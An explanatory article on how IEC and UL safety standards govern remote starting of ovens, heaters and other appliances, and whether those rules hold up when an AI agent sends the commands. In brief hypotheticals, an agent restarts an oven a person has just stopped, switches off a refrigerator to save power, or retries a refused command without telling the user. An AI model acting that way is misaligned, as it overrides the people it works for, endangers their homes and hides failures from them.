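# Safety standards for remotely operated ovens, heaters, garage doors and smoke alarms, and whether they fit AI agents

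## What a remote-operation rule is and how it binds a product

Many ovens, heaters, garage doors and smoke alarms now take commands over the internet. Product safety standards, the technical documents that laboratories test appliances against, limit what those commands may do. Remote operation means controlling an appliance by a command that someone can give out of sight of it, whether by telecommunications, by sound or over a bus system (wiring that links the devices in a building). Depending on the appliance, a standard may allow such commands freely, allow them only after a person has prepared the appliance by hand, or forbid them. These commands used to come from a person with a phone or from a timer that someone had set. They may now also come from an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to choose and send commands to tools or devices in pursuit of a goal.

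### An oven that will not start

Home Connect is the online service that Bosch, Siemens and related brands use for their connected appliances. An owner can start a Home Connect oven from a phone only if someone has first pressed the Remote Start button on the oven's panel. Home Connect's *Remote start* explains that a cook can open the door to check on the food within a 15-minute window, but opening it later cancels the permission, and someone has to press the button again. A local enable is a setting like this one, which a person must make by hand at the appliance before it will respond to remote start commands.

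The same service has different rules for other machines. Coffee machines and refrigerators need no button once the owner has paired them with the app. Washing machines, dishwashers and dryers lose their permission as soon as anyone opens the door, although some models offer a permanent setting. Hobs (cooktops) cannot be started remotely, which Home Connect attributes to local law and safety regulations. The company's reasons for the button include children getting past the child lock and pets being shut inside a machine.

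Both reasons arise because the sender cannot see the appliance. Someone switching on a heater in front of them will probably notice a towel lying on top, and someone pressing the wall button in a garage will probably notice a child under the door. A person with a phone ten miles away will notice neither, and will send the same command whether or not the hazard is there. According to Sub-Zero Group's *E Series Oven Remote Ready Setup with App*, a user who sets up remote starting on a Wolf oven sees a message on the oven's screen asking them to check that the cavity is clear, and then has to open and close the door before the feature works.

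So the button press stands in for a look inside the oven, which may have happened long ago. The Wolf oven's permission never times out, but opening the door cancels it, and nobody can put a pizza box in the oven without opening the door. Home Connect's 15-minute window slightly weakens this protection. A room heater has no door, so a towel can fall on it a minute after someone has checked, and no switch on the heater will detect the change. The same button therefore protects an oven much better than it would protect a heater.

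Makers also distinguish between starting and stopping. On one GE oven, the Remote Enable light must be on before a phone can start the oven, but a phone can change the settings or turn the oven off without it. Samsung does not let anyone light a gas oven remotely, but once someone has lit it at the range, a phone can adjust the temperature or turn it off. Turning an oven off remotely is hardly ever dangerous, but changing a setting is less clearly safe because it can raise the temperature.

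### Who writes the standards

Two families of standards cover most of these products. One is the IEC 60335 series on household appliances, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body based in Geneva, and written by its Technical Committee 61. Part 1 (IEC 60335-1) sets general rules for all household appliances. Each of the many Part 2s adds to or changes those rules for one kind of appliance, such as fixed ovens and hobs (Part 2-6) or room heaters (Part 2-30). A test engineer reads the two together, applying a Part 1 clause if the Part 2 has nothing on it and the Part 2's replacement if there is one.

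CENELEC, which adopts the series and adapts it for Europe, counts more than 135 standards that refer to Part 1. A clause on remote operation in Part 1 can therefore apply to well over a hundred kinds of product, from toasters to whirlpool baths, unless the Part 2 for that product overrides it.

The committee's members come from manufacturers, test laboratories, regulators and consumer groups. Retailers also use its standards, but the committee's business plan, IEC (2025), describes them as the only important group without active representation. The plan calls safety standardization for appliances "generally a reactive process", in which the committee amends a standard after a problem turns up in people's homes or a manufacturer wants to certify a new feature. The committee expects remote control and remote servicing to grow, and lists the security of appliances with data connections as continuing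 work. The plan mentions AI only in passing, alongside direct-current supply, as an example of a new technology whose risks the standards help manufacturers manage. A committee that works this way will tend to write rules for AI agents after agents have caused trouble, although the plan says the committee now mixes reactive and proactive work.

In the United States the main author is UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit organization. Its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, dates from 1903, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Safety Science in Action* recounts. It works through technical committees, which it used to call standards technical panels. There are more than 500 of them, with over 4,300 members, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Get Involved in a Technical Committee*. Members vote on proposals. Anyone else can register as a stakeholder and submit proposals or comments,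 which the committee considers, but stakeholders have no vote. In practice, as CPSC's *You Can Help* notes, engineers, designers and others from industry tend to do much of the work on voluntary standards in general. (The CPSC is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator for household goods.)

UL mostly organizes its standards by product. UL's *Kitchen safety standards* lists UL 858 for household electric ranges and ovens and UL 923 for microwave ovens, while UL 325 covers garage door operators. UL and IEC standards overlap in places. For example, the American standard for refrigerators, UL 60335-2-24, is a version of the IEC's Part 2.

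### Certification

Certification is a test laboratory's finding that a product meets a standard. The laboratory is usually a private company, such as Intertek or UL Solutions, and need not have helped write the standard. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognizes such laboratories, each for a defined list of standards. After certifying a product, a laboratory authorizes the manufacturer to put the laboratory's registered mark on it. OSHA's requirements for certified equipment protect people at work, according to its explanation of the program, so they do not require anyone to buy a certified oven for a house.

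A new edition of a standard may take years to affect the products people own. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018) announced a new edition of UL 60730-1, the American version of the IEC's general standard for automatic electrical controls. The new edition had added requirements for functions that a remote signal can trigger. New designs had to meet the fourth or fifth edition after October 2018, and the fifth after October 2023. Controls that already had a certificate could keep it under the older edition, unless a design change required a new certification decision or a later requirement made them meet a newer edition. Two ovens with the same mark may therefore have met different requirements for remote commands.

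### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Most of these standards are voluntary, in the sense that no law orders a manufacturer to follow them. They bind anyway, by several routes.

One way a voluntary standard can bind a product is through the regulator. Since 1981, the U.S. Code has required the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own whenever compliance with the voluntary one would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to comply. The CPSC cannot compel anyone to follow a voluntary standard, but GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, describes two other powers. The agency can treat a product's failure to meet the standard as evidence of a "substantial product hazard", a finding that can lead to a recall. It can also issue a rule declaring that the absence of a particular safety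 feature is such a hazard. The agency had done this for hand-held hair dryers without built-in protection against electrocution in water, which allowed customs officers to stop them at the port.

Congress can also write a private standard directly into law. In 1990, it made UL 325's entrapment protection requirements for garage door openers a federal rule. These requirements call for devices that stop or reverse a closing door when a person or object is in its way.

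In Europe, directives and regulations such as the Low Voltage Directive and the Radio Equipment Directive set broad safety goals. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the European Commission has cited for this purpose, its product is legally presumed to meet those goals. The Commission can withhold or restrict that recognition, as it did with the previous European edition of Part 1. CENELEC reported in mid-2026 that an amendment to address the restrictions was at its final vote.

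Retailers and courts also give manufacturers reasons to comply with voluntary standards. GAO found that some shops will not stock a product without proof of compliance, such as a certification mark. In injury lawsuits, courts generally accept failure to meet a voluntary standard as relevant evidence of a defect or negligence, while compliance helps the manufacturer but does not usually settle the case. Some industry representatives and consumer groups told GAO that compliance reaches 90 percent for some standards, but this figure is old and based on impressions, since nobody was tracking compliance systematically. Interviewees also said compliance was weaker for cheap goods, goods sold mainly online, and goods made by many small or overseas factories. An unbranded plug-in Wi-Fi heater fits that description fairly well.

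Installation codes apply to equipment that an electrician wires into a building. The National Electrical Code is a model code published by a private body, the National Fire Protection Association, and becomes law when a state or city adopts it. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *NEC 2026 adoption review minutes* (2025) show one state reviewing the latest edition article by article. In *NEC 110.3(B) Explained*, on a building-code forum, jar546 reproduces Section 110.3(B), which requires people to install and use listed equipment (roughly, certified equipment) according to the instructions that come with its listing. If the instructions for a listed, hard-wired heater rule out an external remote switch, an installer who adds one violates the code, and an inspector can reject the work.

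### Operating controls and protective controls

The standards distinguish two kinds of control inside an appliance. An operating control runs the appliance in normal use, like the thermostat that holds an oven at 200°C. A protective control stops the appliance when something goes wrong, like the thermal cut-out that disconnects the heating element if the thermostat sticks and the temperature keeps climbing.

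Software now does much of this work, so IEC 60730-1 and its American version also classify control functions by how far safety depends on them. Class A functions are those on which the safety of the equipment does not rely, and a room thermostat is the usual example. Class B functions prevent unsafe operation, such as the lock that keeps a washing machine's door shut while the drum spins. The difference shows up in the design work: Class B software has to come with measures that catch faults in its own processor and memory before they make the machine dangerous, and Class A software does not. (A further class, C, covers special hazards such as explosion in gas burners.)

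The important clause in UL 60730-1 for remote commands covers "smart enabled controls", which respond to outside signals. As Intertek reproduces the clause, these signals may change how a control operates, within defined limits, but must not interfere with any protective function. A control that combines operating and protective functions must pass as a protective control. A phone may therefore raise an oven from 180°C to 200°C, but it may not change the point at which the cut-out trips. The clause applies whoever sent the signal, so it works as well against a confused AI agent as against a confused owner.

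Protective controls respond to faults in the appliance, but an oven with a pizza box inside may have no fault. The thermostat works and the temperature is ordinary for baking, but the cardboard still chars. Only somebody who knows what is in the oven can prevent that, and the local enable covers this case.

### The path of a command

Suppose a person tells an AI agent to have dinner ready at seven, without mentioning the oven. The agent works out that the oven needs preheating, picks a temperature and a time, and composes a start command. This differs from a voice assistant relaying "preheat the oven to 200", where a human chose the action and the software only passed it on.

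The command then travels through other people's software, which may be a voice service, a home hub or just the manufacturer's servers. For physical Home Connect appliances outside China, programs send their requests to a single Home Connect internet address, and the servers there pass them on to the appliance.

The appliance checks a remote start command against its local enable, the setting that allows remote starting. Home Connect's *States*, a reference page for programmers, describes this setting as a true-or-false value. A person can change it at the appliance, but software can only switch it off. It also switches itself off after a set period, usually 24 hours. Programs can also read whether the door is open and whether someone is operating the machine by hand. Home Assistant's *Home Connect*, the documentation for a popular home hub, accordingly lists remote start among its sensors,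 which are read-only. An agent can therefore find out that the oven will reject a remote start, but it has no command to allow one.

This check applies whether a command comes through the manufacturer's app or a voice assistant. Whirlpool's *The oven isn’t set to remote control* states that Alexa follows the same safety restrictions as the company's app, and KitchenAid's *The oven isn't set to remote control* states the same about Google Assistant.

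The product standard applies to the last part of this path, the appliance and its certified accessories, and to the communication hardware. Under the clauses that Intertek reproduces, a communication module that is part of the control must meet the control standard, and a separate module that connects the control to the telecommunication network must meet an electrical safety standard for communications equipment. A laboratory can check how an oven responds to a message, but it has no mandate to check why someone sent the message or whether the sender asked if anyone was home.

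The rules that exist for software controlling an appliance remotely come mostly from contracts. Home Connect's *How it works* sets conditions for developers who connect their software to its service. They must show users error messages, such as the one for a program that cannot start because the door is open, and they may not tell users that one program has started when a different one has. The first condition probably matters more for an agent than for an app, because an agent whose command is refused may try something else without telling the user that the oven door was open. But the condition is a term between a company and its developers, and an oven can earn its certification mark whether or not they comply.

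## The general IEC rule for household appliances

The IEC has required something like the Remote Start button since May 2006. Amendment 2 to the 2001 edition of *Household and similar electrical appliances*, Part 1 (2006), defined remote operation and set four rules for it. The appliance must have a switch that stops it, its running time must be set before it starts, its own controls must override remote ones, and someone must set it by hand to accept remote control. Many appliances are exempt from some of these rules.

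India has adopted the sixth edition of Part 1, from 2020, without alteration, so its full text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Household and Similar Electrical Appliances* (2024). The requirements in the four clauses match those of 2006 word for word, but the definitions around them have changed considerably, and a new annex covers commands received over networks.

### What counts as remote

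The 2006 amendment introduced the definition of remote operation (3.1.12), which covers commands sent by sound, telecommunications or bus systems that "can be initiated out of sight of the appliance". The word "can" means that the sender's actual position does not matter. Someone who starts an oven from an app while standing next to it is operating it remotely, because the same app would also work out of sight of the oven.

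Infrared alone does not count as remote because an infrared handset needs a fairly clear path to the appliance, so the person holding it is normally in the room and can see what they are switching on. Sound does count because it travels around corners and through open doors. Someone can shout a command from the stairs, or a microphone can pick one up from the television.

A note to the 2006 definition added that infrared might form part of a larger telecommunication, sound or bus system. Small hubs now work this way, receiving a command from a phone over Wi-Fi and repeating it in infrared. They allow commands from out of sight, but the appliance itself has an ordinary infrared receiver. A laboratory testing the appliance on its own would find nothing that counts as remote operation, so it would have no reason to ask for a manual setting. The 2020 edition keeps the exclusion for a line-of-sight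 infrared signal by itself, and its note no longer mentions larger systems. An AI agent connected to such a hub could therefore start an appliance that never had to meet any of the four rules.

### The four rules

**The stop switch (22.40).** An appliance for remote operation must have a switch that stops it, unless the appliance is exempt. The part of the switch that the user presses or turns must be easy to see and reach. The 2020 edition adds, in clause 22.55, that users must be able to tell a stop control from the other controls by its shape, size, surface texture or position. These rules help someone who is in the kitchen when the oven comes on unexpectedly, but they don't help when nobody is home.

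**The running time (22.49).** This clause does help when nobody is home. A remotely operated appliance must not start until its running time has been set, unless it switches itself off at the end of a cycle or can run continuously without a hazard. The IEC's note gives ovens as an example of an appliance that needs a set running time. The oven then doesn't depend on a later "off" command, which might never arrive if the connection drops or the program that started the oven crashes.

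However, the clause sets no maximum time and does not require a person to choose the time or enter it at the appliance. An app or an AI agent can send "start" and "60 minutes" together, and the clause would also allow ten hours.

**Priority for the appliance's own controls (22.50).** Controls on the appliance, if it has any, "shall take priority over controls actuated by remote operation". If someone turns an oven off at the panel while a phone is sending it a command to stay on, the oven must turn off. The rule has no exemptions, so it applies to fans as well as ovens.

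The clause does not specify how long this priority lasts, so it is less clear what should happen next. Suppose a person notices that the oven is on and presses stop. An agent that has to have dinner ready at seven then finds the oven off and sends the start command again. The oven will reject the command if pressing stop also cancelled the remote setting, but it may well start if the setting is still active. A laboratory could reasonably accept either design. A person using a phone could make the same mistake, but would probably wonder who had turned the oven off.

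Clause 22.51 requires a local enable, meaning that someone must adjust a control on the appliance by hand to its remote setting before remote operation will work. The appliance must also visibly indicate that it is in that setting.

The lit indicator warns people near the appliance, who may not be the ones holding the phone, that it may come on without anyone touching it. Elsewhere in the 2006 amendment, a note on electrical interference lists three careless habits that make an unintended start dangerous: storing small appliances while they are still plugged in, putting flammable things on the working surface of a heating appliance, and leaving objects near motorized appliances that nobody expects to start. The note concerns appliances that interference switches on by accident, but a remote command creates the same danger for someone who does not expect it.

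The same amendment introduced a test for restarting after a dip in the power supply. The tester lowers the voltage until the appliance stops responding and notes the level. Later, the tester holds the voltage about 10 percent below that level for a minute, then restores it. The appliance must either continue from the same point in its cycle or wait for someone to restart it by hand. Appliances that can safely restart at any point are exempt. So the committee was already treating an unexpected start as a hazard, even when no remote command caused it.

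Clause 22.51 requires less than many ovens already do. The remote setting does not have to expire, cancel itself when the door opens, or depend on anyone looking inside. Home Connect's 15-minute window goes further than Part 1, though the IEC made its own additions for ovens and induction hobs in 2024. Part 1 would allow a switch that the owner turns to "remote" on the day the oven arrives and never touches again. Such a switch would show only that somebody once agreed to remote control in general.

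### Who is exempt

The stop switch and the manual setting are unnecessary on an appliance that can operate continuously, automatically or remotely "without giving rise to a hazard". The exemption from the running time is narrower, since operating "automatically" or "remotely" is not enough: the appliance must end its own cycle or be safe to run continuously. Here is how the rules work out for three common appliances:

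| Clause | Fan | Washing machine | Oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.40: stop switch | Exempt | Depends on the hazards | Required |
| 22.49: running time set first | Exempt | Exempt, because the cycle ends by itself | Required |
| 22.50: own controls take priority | Required | Required | Required |
| 22.51: manual setting and indicator | Exempt | Depends on the hazards | Required |

A fan can run all night in an empty room, and the IEC names fans among its examples of exempt appliances. An agent can switch a fan on at any time, without anyone having to prepare it by hand.

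The IEC names the oven as an appliance that needs a running time and leaves it off the lists of exempt appliances. An oven that comes on at the wrong moment can burn anything left inside.

The rule is harder to apply to washing machines. The IEC uses them as an example of a cycle that ends automatically, which settles the question of running time. But its examples for the stop switch and the manual setting don't include washing machines, so the manufacturer and the laboratory have to judge whether a particular machine can run automatically without a hazard. The risk of a leaking hose or a cat in the drum would count against it. Home Connect's practice differs between washing machine models, which suggests the answer is not obvious.

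The exemption leaves a lot to this kind of judgment. Its reasoning is nearly circular, since it excuses an appliance from the safeguards for remote operation because the appliance can operate remotely without a hazard, and the clauses specify no test beyond inspection. The IEC's examples help, but they aren't a complete list. Besides fans, they include refrigerators, air conditioners, water heaters with a storage tank, and the motors that move awnings, shutters, windows, gates and doors. The inclusion of door motors is surprising, because a closing garage door can injure a child.

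The exemption also depends only on whether an appliance is dangerous while running. A refrigerator can run continuously without a hazard, so it needs no manual setting. An agent trying to save electricity might switch one off for a day and spoil the food, and nothing in the four clauses would prevent this.

### The new definitions of 2020

The sixth edition split the old definition in two. Remote communication now means any transmission of data between an appliance and an "entity", by means such as radio, sound or a bus system, where the transmission can begin out of sight of the appliance. Remote operation means controlling the appliance by remote communication. Checking an oven's temperature from the office is only remote communication, while changing the temperature is also remote operation, as is changing a motor's speed, moving a part, or starting or stopping the appliance.

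Because the definition mentions stopping, a strict reading of 22.51 would prevent anyone from switching an oven off by phone unless someone had first put the oven in its remote setting. The American GE oven described earlier can be switched off remotely without its Remote Enable light on, which seems safer. The wording allows the strict reading, though it would be strange for a laboratory to insist on it.

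The IEC defines an "entity" as a person, device, appliance, product or service that interacts with an appliance. An AI agent is a product or service in the ordinary sense, so its commands count as remote operation and the four rules already apply to them. But the rules don't distinguish between commands chosen by a person and commands chosen by software.

The edition's definition of a public network covers any network whose signals are not confined to the physical space of the home. Its examples include signals sent over power lines and local area networks, with or without a gateway to the outside. Ordinary home Wi-Fi is therefore public, because a neighbor can pick it up. An agent running on a computer in the home would normally be using a public network in this sense, even if its commands never reached the internet.

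### Annex U and public networks

Annex U sets requirements for appliances that communicate over public networks. It is meant to prevent unauthorized access and the effects of failed transmissions where either could make the appliance unsafe. It generally does not cover privacy.

Another new clause, 22.62, determines which appliances have to meet the annex. UL says the new requirements are meant to keep unauthorized access from impairing product safety. In keeping with that purpose, the clause applies when an appliance receives software or data that its compliance with the safety clauses depends on, such as a timer or an algorithm that limits temperature. It also applies when the data concerns only other functions but could disturb the safety software because the programs are poorly separated. It does not apply to appliances that only send data, or to those whose safety measures are all independent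 of software.

An oven that receives its running time over Wi-Fi probably has to meet Annex U, because 22.49 makes the running time part of compliance. A fan that relies on a thermal fuse in its motor and has no safety software doesn't have to meet Annex U, so Part 1 does not require it to check who is switching it on, though that check matters little for a fan.

For appliances within its scope, the annex requires the following, among other things:

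- Remote communication must wait for authorization, meaning a check that the other party has the authority it needs. This must rest on authentication, a cryptographic check that each party is who or what it claims to be.
- Once communication is authorized, cryptography must also protect the data from alteration. The appliance or its accessories must do this work themselves and may not leave it to the home router.
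- The software that handles communication must sit in separate modules from the software that keeps the appliance safe.
- The appliance must be protected against hazards from messages that arrive from several sources, at once or in sequence.
- The safe operation of the appliance must not depend on remote communication. If there is doubt, the laboratory disables the communication and runs the relevant safety tests without it.

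The last requirement is probably the most useful one for a house with an AI agent. An oven must stay safe even if the agent stops responding halfway through a roast, so a manufacturer cannot argue that the oven is safe because an app, cloud service or agent will turn it down in time.

The rule on commands from several sources could also help when a phone and two agents all send commands to one appliance. But it covers only conflicts that create a hazard, and the annex lets the manufacturer decide which command takes priority.

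### What a verified message proves

The annex lets the manufacturer choose the cryptography and refers to a series of international standards. One of them covers message authentication codes, a fairly simple example of what this kind of protection can and cannot do.

Suppose the oven and the manufacturer's server share a secret key, *k*. To send the message *m*, "start, 180°C, 60 minutes", the server calculates a short tag from the key and the message, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), and sends *m* and *t* together. The oven repeats the calculation on the message it receives and compares the result with *t*. If somebody has changed 180 to 250 along the way, the two will not match and the oven discards the message. An attacker who does not have *k* has practically no chance of working out the right tag for the altered message.

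An attacker could still record a genuine start command and send it again the next day, when its tag would still be correct. To prevent this, the server can number its messages and include the number *n* in the calculation, so that *t* = MAC(*k*, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means joining the two. The oven then rejects any message whose number is not higher than that of the last one it accepted. The annex's table of acceptable measures includes sequence numbers of this kind, along with time stamps and time-outs. The table covers messages that have been repeated, deleted, inserted, reordered, corrupted, delayed or forged. It refers to IEC 62280, a railway standard on safety-related communication, for further examples.

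As long as the key stays secret, a correct tag shows that a holder of the key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the command is sensible, because the server can calculate an equally valid tag for "start, 250°C, ten hours".

Annex U does include one check on content. The appliance must detect a message that has the right format but contains information outside the range expected for its type. An oven should therefore detect a request for 900°C, but this check would not catch a request for 250°C when there is a pizza box inside, because 250°C is within range.

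The tag also doesn't show that a person chose the action. Requests to Home Connect appliances pass through the company's servers, as described earlier, so the oven's connection is to a server. The server separately checks which account a request belongs to. If the owner has given an agent access to that account, the server sends the agent's request with the same cryptographic protection as a request from the owner's phone. The agent is authorized, but the owner may have granted that access months ago, and the oven has no way to check whether the owner wanted this particular action.

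The protection against repeated messages has a similar limit. It blocks copies of an earlier message, whether a fault resends it or an attacker replays a recording. Requests from an agent stuck in a loop would still get through, because each would be a new message with a fresh number and a valid tag.

Annex U requires a person's consent only for installing software. The person responsible for the appliance must approve each installation or switch on automatic updates. For starting the appliance, Part 1 relies on the manual setting in 22.51, so an exempt appliance has no such check.

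Two more general provisions might still apply to a badly designed product. Clause 4 requires appliances to be safe in normal use even when people are careless in ordinary ways, and the introduction says that an appliance can meet every clause and still fall short if a laboratory finds that some other feature makes it less safe. A laboratory could apply the second provision to an oven with a built-in agent that kept overriding its owner. It could do much less about an agent that another company runs on a distant server, because that agent is not part of the appliance being tested.

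### The amendment of October 2025

The latest change to Part 1 is Amendment 1 to the sixth edition, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025). It adds definitions of partitioning, software separation and safety-related software. Partitioning means splitting software into modules with different functions and defined interfaces, so that a non-safety module is less likely to overwrite the memory of a safety module on the same chip. Annex U already required this kind of separation for communication software. The new definitions should help manufacturers and laboratories agree on whether an oven's software is separated in this way.

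The contents list of the consolidated edition 6.1, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), shows a new table on the principles of partitioning. In Annex U, the table of measures against unauthorized access and transmission faults is now headed "Acceptable measures" instead of "Examples of acceptable measures", the heading in IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020). This may mean that manufacturers have less freedom to use a measure that is not in the table.

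The free previews of the amendment and of edition 6.1 don't show whether the amendment also changed the four rules, because both end among the definitions, well before clause 22. The IEC sells the rest. iTeh Standards' *Amendment 1* (2025), a reseller's summary, emphasizes updated references, new terms, and rules for appliances that run on batteries or direct current. The contents lists show clause 22 growing from about twelve pages to fourteen and Annex U from four to five, so the committee has probably added something to both, though some of the growth could be layout. The 2020 wording of 22.40 and 22.49 to 22.51 is the latest that anyone can confirm without buying the amendment.

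Most products will not reflect the amendment for some time. The committee recommends that countries adopt it 12 to 36 months after publication, between October 2026 and October 2028. The sixth edition also works only with Part 2s written for it. If an appliance's Part 2 still belongs to the fifth edition, the laboratory uses the older Part 1, which has the manual setting but not Annex U. Such an appliance may need to be enabled locally without having to check cryptographically who is sending it commands.

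## Ovens started from a phone

Under Part 1 of the IEC standard, an owner could turn an oven to its remote setting once and leave it there for years. The American standard for electric ovens, UL 858, was stricter until November 2017. For a remote start, it required either a button press within ten minutes or a door that had stayed closed. It now appears to accept a single setting that never expires, with a warning in the manual against storing things in the oven.

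### What Supplement SA covers

UL's rules for connected ovens are in the standard's Supplement SA, which covers "smart enabled" ranges. Intertek's *SUN*, an update notice for manufacturers, lists the supplement as new and gives July 24, 2016 as the deadline for already certified ranges to comply.

UL's standard for electric ranges covers wall ovens and counter-mounted units as well as ranges, which combine a cooktop with one or more ovens, according to the listing for its latest revision, *Standard for Household Electric Ranges* (2026). Gas ranges have a separate standard, ANSI Z21.1, so Samsung must have some reason other than Supplement SA for not letting a phone light a gas oven.

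Section SA3 lists what a control receiving outside signals must not do. Most of the items prevent interference with the oven's protective controls, much as UL 60730-1 does. Intertek's notice of March 2018 reproduces two items that go further. One covers the locks and interlocks that keep people away from hot or live parts. The other prohibits a signal from changing the order in which controls act if that would leave a protective control doing an operating control's job. Suppose the thermostat normally holds an oven at 200°C and a cut-out trips at 300°C. If a remote command bypassed the thermostat, the oven would heat to 300°C before the cut-out switched it off, and there would be no backup if the cut-out failed.

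None of this prevents an ordinary baking command at the wrong moment. That is the job of SA3.4, which sets conditions for starting unattended modes remotely: baking, convection, steaming and broiling with the door closed. (SA3.2(d) bans remote operation of attended modes, such as cooktop cooking.)

### The rule before November 2017

The earlier SA3.4 gave manufacturers two ways to offer remote starting. In one, the user chose a cooking mode on the phone, and somebody then had to press a "Remote Operation Start" button on the oven within 10 minutes, or the oven cancelled the program. The program could include start and stop times, so a cook could apparently set it up at breakfast, press the button and come home to a hot oven at six, but nobody could decide at the office to turn the oven on.

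Manufacturers could also let users start an oven from anywhere, if they used the door as a check. The user first had to close the door and set the oven to remote mode by hand. If anyone opened the door before heating began, the oven cancelled that setting. To restore it, someone had to close the door and then do something else at the oven, such as pressing the remote mode button again. As long as the door stayed closed, the user could change, cancel and restart the cycle remotely.

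Someone could give permission for a remote start without looking inside the oven. But opening the door afterwards cancelled the permission, so nobody could add anything while it was still active.

### One setting by hand

For a remote start, the revision of November 1, 2017 requires only that the user first set a control at the oven by hand, such as a button or switch, to enable remote operation. After that, the user may use remote functions repeatedly "regardless of door openings or local use of the appliance".

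UL almost certainly deleted the ten-minute limit and the door conditions, although the exact final text can't be confirmed from Intertek's notice. The notice was supposed to underline new wording and strike out old wording, but the online copy has lost the strikethrough, so the two run together. The items on self-cleaning, cancellation and uploads each carry two letters, "d) b)", "e) c)" and "f) d)", so three earlier items, a to c, must have become one. Those three contained the ten-minute limit and the door conditions, which would also contradict the new permission. Clause 87.16 is further evidence of the deletion, because it requires a warning for ranges that still accept remote commands after someone opens the door, and the old SA3.4 did not allow such ranges.

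Manufacturers could use the new text for new products at once, and had until September 1, 2020 to update existing certificates. Later revisions seem not to have changed SA3.4. Intertek's September 2025 notice on that year's revisions mentions no change to it, and UL's summary of the July 2026 revision lists only steam cooking and a test that uses a hot wire to simulate a failing electrical connection. But UL also revised the standard in August 2023, and neither document describes that revision, so anyone who needs the current wording should check the standard itself.

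UL didn't explain in the 2018 notice why it made the change. Convenience is an obvious reason, because under the door rule anyone who baked most days had to set the oven again after every meal. Safety is also an argument for dropping a daily button press, since people who press the same button every evening probably stop looking inside first. But that argument is weaker against the door check, which cancelled the permission whether or not anyone was paying attention.

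### The warning that replaced the door check

Clause 87.16 requires an extra statement in the manual of any smart range that does not disable remote operation when the door opens. The statement begins "This appliance is configurable to allow remote operation at any time" and includes an instruction not to store flammable or heat-sensitive things inside the appliance, on top of it or near the surface units. Nobody may start a cooktop remotely, but an oven's vent often opens near the surface units, so a remotely started oven can still heat things left there.

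Intertek's notice lists the warning under the February 2017 revision and the new SA3.4 under the November one. Either UL introduced the warning nine months before the design it describes, or Intertek put the warning under the wrong heading. This hardly matters in practice because the notice gives the same 2020 deadline for both.

A range that still cancels its remote setting when the door opens doesn't need the statement. A buyer who finds the statement in a manual can therefore guess that the range lacks this feature, although a cautious manufacturer might print the statement anyway.

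Manuals for smart ranges repeat the statement almost word for word, sometimes at the end of a long list of safety instructions, after the advice on pan handles, grease fires and aluminum foil. Many people won't read that far. The person who enabled remote operation may have read the manual, but the person using the oven may be a visiting grandparent or a new tenant who has never seen it. The door check protected those people too, because it worked whether or not they knew about it. Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard or guard against it, and use warnings only for the danger that remains, but here UL chose a warning over the door check.

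### A plastic tray in July

Suppose an owner enables remote operation in March. In June, somebody clears the counter and puts a plastic tray in the oven. In July, the oven receives a command to preheat to 200°C while nobody is home.

| Rule | March | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old SA3.4, button press after programming | There is no lasting setting to make | The tray goes in | The oven cancels the program after 10 minutes, because nobody presses the button |
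| Old SA3.4, setting made with the door closed | The owner sets the oven to remote | Opening the door cancels the setting | The oven does not start |
| SA3.4 since November 2017 | The owner enables remote operation | The setting stays on | The oven heats the tray |
| IEC Part 1, clause 22.51 | The owner turns a control to remote, and the oven indicates this | The setting and the indication stay on | The oven heats the tray for a running time set beforehand |

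The old door rule would have cleared the setting the first time anyone opened the oven after that day in March, much earlier than June.

People could still defeat both old rules, which required someone to go to the oven but not to check it. Someone could put the tray in, close the door and press the remote button out of habit, and the July command would then work. With the ten-minute press, a teenager at home could press the button when asked, without looking inside.

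Under the current American text, the oven heats without a fault. Polypropylene, a common kitchen plastic, melts at around 160°C, so the tray is ruined before the oven reaches its target temperature. The thermostat is working properly, so the cut-out doesn't trip. Laboratory heating tests wouldn't reveal the problem either. CENELEC's draft European version of Part 2-6, which reproduces the IEC's text, defines normal operation for an oven as running it empty with the door closed, at about 220°C for fan ovens and 240°C for others.

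The general IEC rule gives the same result in July, with two differences. In June, the person holding the tray could have noticed that the oven was in its remote setting, although people easily stop noticing a light that stays on for three months. (SA3.4 doesn't mention an indicator, but Supplement SA's marking requirements might.) The IEC also limits running time, so the oven will eventually switch itself off, but an hour is still long enough to fill a kitchen with smoke.

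It also matters who sends the July command. An owner with a phone might remember the tray, especially if they put it there. An AI agent preheating for dinner would know about it only if someone had mentioned it or a camera showed it. The current SA3.4 treats the two commands alike, and it required someone to act at the oven only for the March setting.

### The IEC's addition for ovens

The IEC has since added new requirements for the remote operation of ovens to supplement the general rule. They appear in clause 22.51 of the seventh edition of Part 2-6, published on August 23, 2024, and the edition's official listing includes them among the main changes (IEC, 2024).

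According to the introduction to Part 2-6, when a Part 2 adds nothing on a hazard, the committee has judged the general requirements sufficient. Part 2-6 does add to clause 22.51, so the committee must have decided that a manual setting and an indicator were not enough for ovens. It may have added a door check, a time limit or something else, but the free preview stops in clause 7, and the addition can be read only in the paid standard.

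A note in the preview's definitions classes dimming the display or changing the buzzer from a distance as remote communication only. The manual setting therefore does not apply to those commands, and an app can offer them at any time.

Manufacturers could go on using the 2015 European oven standard until about 2030 if the timetable for its replacement holds. CENELEC's members had until February 13, 2026 to comment on the draft, and the Slovenian standards institute expects to publish its version in April 2027. The draft proposes that countries withdraw conflicting standards 36 months after the European text becomes available.

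The American standard relaxed its rule for ovens in 2017, and the IEC added to its own in 2024. A manufacturer selling one model in both markets may need to program the remote setting differently for each, or use the stricter version in both.

### What manufacturers do

The current SA3.4 allows manufacturers to keep the door check, and some have. The Wolf oven described earlier works much like the old door rule. Home Connect ovens are laxer than that rule in one respect, because they have a 15-minute grace period and the old American text had none. But their permission also expires, which neither version of SA3.4 requires.

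Makers also differ on what happens when someone uses the oven by hand. On some ovens, pressing Stop on the panel also switches off remote control, so an agent that finds the oven off and tries to restart it will fail. SA3.4 does not require this. It allows the remote setting to stay on after "local use", which presumably includes a person pressing Stop because they did not want the oven on.

### Ovens that came on at night

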